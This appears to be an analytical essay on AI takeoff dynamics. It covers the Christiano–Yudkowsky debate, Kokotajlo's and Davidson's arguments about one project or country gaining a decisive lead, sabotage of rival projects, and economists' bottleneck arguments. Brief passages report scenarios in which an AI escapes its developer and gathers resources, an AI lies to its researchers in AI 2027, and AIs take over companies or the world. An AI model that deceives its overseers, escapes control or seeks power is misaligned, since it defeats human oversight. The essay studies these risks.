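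They disagreed more clearly about the economy. Christiano thought AI would probably earn trillions of dollars a year, and attract trillions in investment, before it became powerful enough to end the world. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled this out, because regulators would keep AI from improving most industries. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said such growth would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. But he could win a bet against it only once the world was ending.

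Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. Their forecasts therefore agree until that point, and nobody could check them afterward. Christiano said he could accept this, but that Yudkowsky should then stop claiming that events had proved him right. That is reasonable, because a theory that allows both smooth progress and sudden jumps before the end cannot gain much support from either.

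Forecasters on the site Metaculus still moved towards Yudkowsky's view after the debate. Their estimated chance that takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition fell by about four percentage points, to 69%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano lost. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a chance of less than 8% that an AI would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked credibility rather than money. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, someone who had trusted both men equally could trust him up to twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. If none did, that person could trust Christiano only about 10% more than Yudkowsky. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to shift much less, because neither of them had studied the question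 carefully.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said it tested its model under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. A comment on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

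Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but his win is only weak evidence that AI advances in jumps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. He had also said in advance that the bet would not reveal much about progress in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in theorem proving.

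### A design unlike today's language models

Even if progress with language models stays smooth, a jump could come from another approach to AI. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger raised the possibility of an undiscovered algorithm that could reason about science as well as people do while using little computing power. He said that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and that he did not see why a history of mostly small innovations should make it unlikely.

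The researcher Steven Byrnes gave the most developed recent version of this argument in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks the human brain uses a fairly simple, general learning method, which lets people master things evolution never prepared them for, such as flying aircraft or founding companies. Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written. Byrnes expects someone to find an algorithm that learns more like the brain does, and thinks it would become far more capable than a language model while needing surprisingly little computing power.

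He also argues that nobody would see it coming, because until the new design nearly works, it will do worse than language models at almost everything and look like one more obscure research project. Once it does anything impressive, he guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that in a year, even without the AI improving itself. Slightly worse versions would exist, as Christiano expects, but nobody would pay for them because language models would be better. Rivals with the best language models would have years of experience with the wrong kind of system.

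The argument depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. If that algorithm needs little computing power, a small team could build the system, but so could others once they learned roughly how it works. The first team would stay ahead only if its system became dominant before the idea spread.

The clearest evidence against Byrnes's view would be language models that could do everything the best human scientists do, including learning an unfamiliar field over many months and producing original ideas in it. The olympiad results are a small step in that direction, since the problems were new, but each one takes hours rather than months. It would also count against his view if a brain-like system became moderately useful and then needed years of work by thousands of people to get much better, because rivals would have time to catch up. The same is true if language models discover the new design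 themselves, because the laboratories with the best models would then probably get to it first.

Yudkowsky still thinks a sudden jump is quite possible, but his own case now relies less on one. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), includes a story in which an AI escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers well before it becomes vastly more intelligent than people. This fits what he told Christiano in 2021, that he would expect everyone to die even if AI advanced through many small innovations at competing companies.

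## The view that a small lead can become decisive without a jump

Some people think an AI project could come to dominate its rivals without any one system leaping past everything before it, as Yudkowsky's original case required. The project would start slightly ahead and stay ahead while everything sped up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, but within months he found a serious mistake in his argument.

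### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo began with the history of war. He borrowed chess's Elo rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were also obsolete by 1860, because navies had started to build iron-hulled steamships. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

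Thirty years' worth of progress would take three years if progress became ten times faster, and about four months if it became a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were reasonably common in technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still built its own bomb four years after the United States did.

In his sketch of a takeoff, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress, and much of that range falls short of the 30 years he thought a conqueror would need.

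One critic also questioned the history, pointing out that a 1939 Germany sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel for its tanks because it depended on a world economy that did not yet exist. Kokotajlo replied that it would have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The same critic compared Kokotajlo's imaginary wars to the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States suffered a political defeat despite its enormous technological lead. The example suggests that a country with a large enough lead to win battles may still be unable to rule the people it defeats.

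Another critic noted that the 30-year figure comes from large countries. An AI project that spends $1 billion a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and it would have to double in size about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth when he landed there, and he ruled the country three years later. But Cortés could draw on most of a continent's technology and had many local allies, so his success is weak evidence of what a small company could do alone.

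### The mistake in the argument

The 2019 argument depended on the leader keeping its head start while progress sped up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused the capability gap, which he measured in ideas, with the lead time.

Take a leader who is one year ahead, and suppose that progress becomes ten times faster:

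- If only the leader speeds up, the follower still needs a year to reach the leader's starting point. In that year, the leader makes ten years' worth of progress at the old rate.
- If both speed up together, the follower reaches the leader's starting point in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The leader has meanwhile made another year's worth of progress, so the capability gap is unchanged, but the lead time has fallen from a year to five weeks.

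If only the leader speeds up at first, the follower may do the same once it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. It would then cover the leader's ten years' worth of progress in one more year. The leader is still a year ahead, but the capability gap is ten times as large. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same.

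He thought the real situation would be a mixture. Suppose the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the comparison with cars, most of the leader's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. To put numbers on this, assume that public research speeds up tenfold for everyone at once, while the follower's own research speeds up only when it reaches the leader's starting point. The follower then advances at 9.1 times the old rate, and it reaches that point in 40 days. By then the leader is 1.1 years' worth of progress ahead. The same calculation works for other mixtures:

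| Share of the leader's progress that comes from its own secret ideas | Lead time after a tenfold speed-up | Capability gap, in years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 weeks | 1.0 |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 1.1 |
| 30% | 7 weeks | 1.4 |
| 90% | 27 weeks | 5.3 |
| 100% | 52 weeks | 10 |

If the leader shares even 10% of its research, its lead time is little more than half what it would be with complete secrecy. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of all progress, holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

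He did not give up the idea entirely. He thought a company that did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The table gives little support for this, since a 30% share puts the leader only 1.4 years' worth of progress ahead. But that figure is for a case where the other 70% is public. If rival companies keep their research secret too, each project has only its own work to build on, and the result is closer to the bottom row.

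For a lead to become decisive, the leader has to keep its best ideas to itself, have enough computing power to use them, and turn them into military or economic strength before its rivals catch up or unite against it.

### Keeping the best ideas secret

Kokotajlo argued that to take over the world, a project only has to have more ideas available than any single rival. He was replying to the common objection that it would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Say that ten projects can all use 1,000 published ideas. The leader has 100 secret ideas and each of the other nine has 50. The nine have 450 secret ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas makes research faster, the leader's advantage in ideas will grow.

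This reply works only if the followers also keep secrets from one another. If they traded all their ideas, each would have 1,450, and the leader would be well behind. Critics pointed out that companies often sell what they know and use the money to develop more. A leader that refuses to sell anything gives up that income.

Kokotajlo answered that a project with rich backers can go for years without a profit, as DeepMind had done while losing its parent company about $1 billion a year. But if AI makes the economy grow as fast as Christiano expected, investors who stay out of the boom could be poor by comparison within a few years. A company can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Both options seem better than relying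 on patient investors.

Keeping secrets is hard for countries, though. England passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, because they depend on people and institutions that would still work at their usual pace.

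In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson returned to this question in a forum discussion of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that if Chinese technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers who took apart a Chinese product would still need months or years to copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson asked why AI would speed up inventing a technology more than copying it, since copying is the same kind of work with extra clues. Kokotajlo turned out to be picturing human engineers, while Davidson was picturing engineers with AI almost as good as the leader's.

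The disagreement therefore depends on how much worse the follower's AI is. Davidson estimated that in a very fast software takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He accepted that copying could then be too slow. But he expected the rapid software progress to end eventually, after which the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, the followers would still have time to catch up.

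Kokotajlo also expects spying to become harder as AIs take over the research, because hardly any people will know the secrets and a human spy cannot join a team of AIs. Davidson agreed but thought that spies probably account for only a small part of how technology spreads, since companies also reveal a lot through what they publish and sell. He gave the example of o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which he thought made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

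### Computing power and the race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a lead of a few months might grow. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It uses its best systems for its own research and sells weaker versions. The Chinese government brings the country's AI researchers into one project, and in February 2027 it steals the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of OpenBrain's latest model.

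The theft helps China, which is two months behind by August, down from about six months a year earlier. But AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times faster and the Chinese project's only 10 times faster. At those rates, OpenBrain makes just over four years of ordinary progress in two months, and the Chinese project would need five months to do the same. The lead would grow again even though both sides were speeding up.

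The main reason is computing power. China has 10% of the world's supply for AI, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. Researchers need computing power to run the AIs that do the research and to test their ideas, so stolen secrets can make up for only part of China's shortage. The American government also considers seizing other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share to 50%.

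In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes most of its progress through its own systems rather than public research, so the scenario avoids Kokotajlo's earlier mistake and sits near the bottom of the table above. But the result depends heavily on the research multipliers, which come from the team's own takeoff forecast. *AI 2027* says the climb from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI better than people at everything could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. A slower climb would give the follower more time to build data centres or obtain chips.

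A member of the team later said that the real race was closer than expected, but still thought one company would probably have a lead of a couple of months within a few years. A lead that small can affect what happens even if it never becomes decisive. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to decide whether to slow down. China is only a few months behind, so OpenBrain could lose its lead if it pauses for safety work.

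The importance of computing power came up again in Kokotajlo's 2025 exchange with Davidson. Kokotajlo tried to imagine Israel outgrowing the rest of the world with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's AI computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped the example halfway through because he realised the United States would catch up quickly. The example worked only if he assumed that the United States would still need another six months to catch up.

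### Turning a lead into wealth or military power

Davidson's case for economic domination appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought being a research organisation. Normal economic growth is roughly exponential, so if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then get faster as an economy got larger, and he illustrated this with a simple equation:

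Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant, the same for every country. Under this equation, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output, everyone else has 40%, and the two sides neither trade with nor copy each other. When the leader's output has grown tenfold, everyone else's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share has risen to 86%. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

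Under the same equation, a leader that starts with less than half of world output is at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded with one another. Davidson thought AI might first raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

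No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagined it reducing output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if the leader still had more than half of the remaining world output, and its economy was soon doubling every year or faster, it would recover quickly. It could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

Davidson found the spread of technology a much more serious objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make enormous profits by helping foreign businesses build new machines. For instance, an AI company might guide workers in a German factory as they built advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson concluded that the leading country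 could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thought such an effort might happen after a coup, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

Anthropic has argued publicly for a version of the second approach. It wants tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, and measures to stop those laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. It thinks such policies could give democracies "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a closely matched race. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

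Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would have to control nearly all advanced AI, then build up more machines and factories than the rest of the world before a rival caught up. He estimated that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of this physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would pass that total if it doubled its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He had expected capital to double about once a year just after AI reached human level. He later thought the company would have a better chance than this comparison suggests, because AI would keep improving in the meantime, but he still thought it would probably fail.

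The leading AI company would also need help from other firms. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Davidson argued that it could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson thought this would take many months, partly because firms like ASML keep important data on machines with no internet connection. A company with only a six-month lead might lose it in that time.

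Even a huge economic lead might not let a country control others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both can threaten to use nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to stop its enemies from retaliating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggested several ways AI might do this, including finding submarines, tracking mobile missile launchers and shooting down missiles. These remain speculative, and a country that relied on them would have to be confident of stopping almost every warhead on its first attempt.

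### Rivals who combine or sabotage the leader

The projects in second and third place could join forces when they saw the leader pulling away. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because he thought AI research depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to share than ordinary goods. He argued that a large coalition would also leak ideas to the leader unless a few people controlled it tightly, in which case it would be a single project that might itself gain a decisive advantage.

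Critics thought a coalition could look much like the ordinary world economy, with companies buying one another's technology and computing power. This seems right if AI research needs a lot of hardware and energy, as it does now. Kokotajlo himself expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength to form. No single project would then dominate, although a few groups could still have most of the power.

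Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. He doubted that a company could do so, since it would need an enormous share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo answered that a company could use AI to lobby officials, influence voters and gradually take control of the government from within, without having to fight it. Kokotajlo was usually imagining a company that its own AIs had already taken over.

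Hendrycks and colleagues think that if AIs could do AI research without human help, the leader could leave its rivals behind even without an intelligence explosion. In their example, one AI can do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They expect rival countries to sabotage the leader before it gets that far ahead.

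Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying on a project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A developer could put its data centre underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The site would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

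Sabotage needs only one determined rival, who, unlike the members of a coalition, does not have to share technology or trust anyone. But it can fail. In *AI 2027*, the United States tries to sabotage the Chinese project after the theft and does little damage, because the Chinese have cut their computers off from outside networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might hesitate to start a war over a research project whose results it could not yet see.

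To make the threat more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Inspectors would have to distinguish ordinary AI services from a project about to pull far ahead, even though both can run on the same chips, and they would have to do it quickly. At the 25-fold research speed in *AI 2027*, a project would make more than six years' worth of algorithmic progress while a government spent three months confirming its suspicions.

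## The view that bottlenecks hold every generation back

Writers who describe a small lead becoming decisive mostly assume that AI will make research many times faster. Others doubt that any generation of AI will speed it up that much. They argue that each improvement is harder to find than the last, that progress is limited by the work AI still cannot do, and that people need years to put a new technology to use. If they are right about research, today's AI will not make the next generation arrive much sooner. If they are right only about adoption, AI could still improve quickly in the laboratory while ordinary life changes slowly.

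### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require growth to stay exponential or faster for a long time. He thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has supplied it.

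One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A forum *Summary* of the paper gives the examples of drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have fallen quickly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By one leading estimate, maintaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

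Chips kept improving even as progress got harder, because the industry kept putting more people and money into research. Human effort grows slowly, since people take decades to raise and train, but a developer can add AI effort as soon as it runs more copies of a better model. The argument is about whether this extra effort outpaces the added difficulty.

Even if each generation of AI helps design the next, progress might barely accelerate, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last. Chess programs need ever larger increases in computing power for each equal gain in playing strength, and a post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, considers what would happen if designing machines were similar. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then at time T it is roughly proportional to T × log T. Between T = 1,000 and T = 10,000 it rises only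 about 13-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth. Nobody knows whether AI design follows this pattern.

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. He later called this a tentative calibration. He thinks that AI doing all the research without human help would still face the same diminishing returns.

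Much of Naam's evidence for a weak loop comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks of different lengths. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for January through July. Extrapolations from benchmark scores would have put that length at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The two sets of tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by the choice of tasks alone.

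Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held generally, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. However, tokens are a poor measure of research effort. Many may go into ordinary programming, and a shortage of chips for experiments could produce the same figures.

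Any such conclusion depends heavily on how much more research additional AI researchers produce. Naam points out that Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume, in an illustrative model, that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from large teams of AI agents suggests logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the team adds only the same fixed amount of output.

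To see how much this matters, suppose that hardware stays fixed and each doubling of software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, and that the first takes a year:

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time needed if twice the researchers do twice the research | Time needed if each doubling of researchers adds the same amount |
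|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 3rd | 4.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 5th | 1.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 10th | 4 days | 6.2 months |
| 17th | Under 3 hours | 13 months |

With proportional returns, each doubling is faster than the last, and all of them fit into 30 months unless something else slows progress. With logarithmic returns, progress speeds up for a few doublings and then slows, until the 17th doubling takes longer than the first. The first two doublings are identical in both cases, so early acceleration would not be enough to distinguish them. If returns were as weak as the token figures imply, every doubling would take about 12% longer than the one before.

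Naam admits that he would like more experimental data on large teams of agents. OpenAI has said that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This makes it harder to dismiss large teams, although it does not show how much 1,000 agents would have achieved.

In the main reply to the argument from diminishing returns, critics accept that ideas get harder to find and try to measure how much harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the number of human researchers has had to grow to sustain that improvement. If software efficiency has been doubling faster than the number of researchers, then AI researchers whose numbers rose with efficiency would more than make up for the growing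 difficulty. The returns to research, r, summarize this comparison in a single number. Forethought concludes that the feedback from better software to more AI researchers could overcome the diminishing returns.

Ord (2026) finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards infinity in a finite time, like the proportional case in the table, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. But he also finds that progress could be faster than exponential without growing in that way, so someone can reject the most extreme kind of explosion and still expect very fast progress.

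The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving Navier–Stokes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his estimate that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would think about ten times faster and work about four times as many hours. Naam accepts that AI can become superhuman at work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, but doubts that this brings superhuman judgement elsewhere. AI research seems to involve both kinds of work, because a program can quickly test whether an idea improves a small model, but testing it on the largest models takes an expensive training run.

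These arguments concern the speed of research. Even if Thorstad and Naam are both right that self-improvement will not run away, AI could still change society a great deal through progress made in the usual way, by buying more chips and hiring more researchers.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones calls the remaining slow tasks "weak links" because they limit how much the fast ones can raise productivity.

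Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them instant. The other ten hours still have to happen, so the project finishes only ten times sooner. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Here a is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster it does that share. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes 9.2 times faster. If the next generation does the same 90% a thousand times faster, the project goes only 9.9 times faster. But if the next generation instead does 95% of the work, and does it instantly, the project goes 20 times faster. In this model, once AI is very fast, a new generation speeds up the project mainly by doing tasks that earlier generations couldn't.

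In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation helps because it moves a task from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Princeton BCF's (2026) summary, automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

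In their slides, Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, machines would need about 114 years to take over 90% of the tasks that people do today. At 20% a year, they would need about ten. The timeline depends heavily on this rate, but the 2% estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" because they made it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they plan to improve it.

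Their forecasts are far below those of most people in the AI industry. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports their suggestion that AI could make output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion detectable some time after 2100. Even in their fastest scenario, growth reaches only 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate, an economy takes almost six years to double. That is too slow for Christiano's four-year doubling but several times faster than the world economy grows now.

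Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. The historical record also comes mostly from machines built for one purpose. These machines could not learn other tasks, so each new task needed a new invention, and people kept doing many tasks themselves. If one general AI can learn most of the remaining tasks, many weak links could disappear at about the same time. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, but long-distance trucking in the United States employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

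This argument is mainly about economic output, and so about social effect, but it also applies to research. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who concluded that bottlenecks in producing ideas can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of that work. AI laboratories have bottlenecks too. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* notes that building a new model takes theorists, programmers, systems engineers, people who find or generate training data, and safety teams, and that some of their work is easier to automate than the rest.

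Experiments can be a bottleneck too, because a cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but still has to wait for the results. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that made progress by testing hypotheses, with intelligence affecting only which hypothesis an agent picked. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. AI research mostly happens on computers, so it is closer to the fast case than drug trials are, but large training runs still take time, and researchers separately dispute whether computing power would hold AI research back.

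### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. A developer might improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes. A more capable model does little to speed up that work, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

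Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction between AI that improves itself and an economy that does. For the economy to improve itself, people would have to stop being a bottleneck in factories and offices as well as in AI laboratories. Events up to mid-2026 fit this view. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes steady employment and decent but unremarkable productivity growth in the United States, even though AI had started to solve problems that had defeated leading mathematicians.

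Adoption that has been slow so far could still speed up. Noahpinion, citing studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, argues that a technology often has little effect until it is good enough to be worth adopting for a given use, and then spreads quickly in that use. Different uses would reach that point at different times, so overall economic growth could still look fairly smooth.

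A more serious limit on the argument is that AI research does not have to wait for slow adopters such as hospitals, because AI companies can adopt their own systems almost at once. Mint reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Slow adoption elsewhere could still affect research indirectly, because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for chips. Apart from that indirect effect, the argument is about how quickly AI affects society.

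### Reactions to METR's report

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano have since come to expect powerful AI sooner, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

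Naam seems to have kept his view, since Noahpinion's account of the debate covers METR's report and still gives Naam's September argument without mentioning any revision. Other sceptics questioned the finding. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports complaints that Anthropic had redacted too much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

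If METR is right, Naam's figure is probably too low. Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself (a k of 0.1 to 0.2), which by the reactor formula, 1 ÷ (1 − k), would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, which implies a k of about 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's estimate but still well short of the 1 that the loop needs to sustain itself. Gains on well-specified tasks may also overstate the effect on research as a whole.

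## Whether new AI systems compete with older ones or with people

Christiano's argument that weaker systems spread the gains assumes that a new AI competes mainly with its predecessor, but that depends on the task.

### The margin over the next-best product

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of an economy in which every invention eventually loses its market to a better one. Economists call models of this kind quality ladders. Output depends on the quality of the best input that firms can buy:

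Y = A × y^α

Y is output, y is the amount of the input that firms use, α is a number between 0 and 1, and A is the input's quality. Each innovation multiplies A by the same factor, γ, and innovations come more often when more people do research.

If each innovation is 1.2 times as good as the one before it (γ = 1.2), the tenth is about six times as good as the original product. But customers can still buy the ninth, so the seller of the tenth can charge extra only for its 20% improvement over the ninth. The exception is an improvement so large that the older product no longer limits the price.

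Suppose a company pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract. An AI system already on the market does the job equally well for $10, and a new one does it for $6. The new system saves the company $4 rather than $94, because without it the company would have used the old system. At a task that the old system cannot do, the company would still be paying a person:

| Task | By hand | Old system | New system | What the new system adds |
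|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems can do it | $100 | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| Only the new system can do it | $100 | Cannot do it | $6 | $94 |

The $10 has to be the old system's running cost, which may be well below its price. Its owner has already paid to train it, and can cut the price almost to the running cost to keep the customer. The $94 also applies only if somebody was paying $100 for the work. If a task is worth only $30 to a customer, nobody did it before, and the new system adds $24 without replacing anyone.

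Many tasks fall between the two rows. For example, the old system might cost $10 per attempt and succeed half the time, with a person paid $100 to redo the work when it fails. If spotting a failure costs nothing, the average cost is $10 plus half of $100, or $60 per task. A new system that always succeeds for $6 competes with this combination of the old system and a person, and saves $54 per task.

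A new system therefore competes with its predecessor at some tasks and with people at others, and the balance depends on how many tasks it opens up. If all tasks are like the two in the table, a few new ones are enough to change the result:

| Share of tasks that only the new system can do | Average gain per task | Part of the gain from those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.90 | 19% |
| 4% | $7.60 | 49% |
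| 10% | $13.00 | 72% |
| 25% | $26.50 | 89% |

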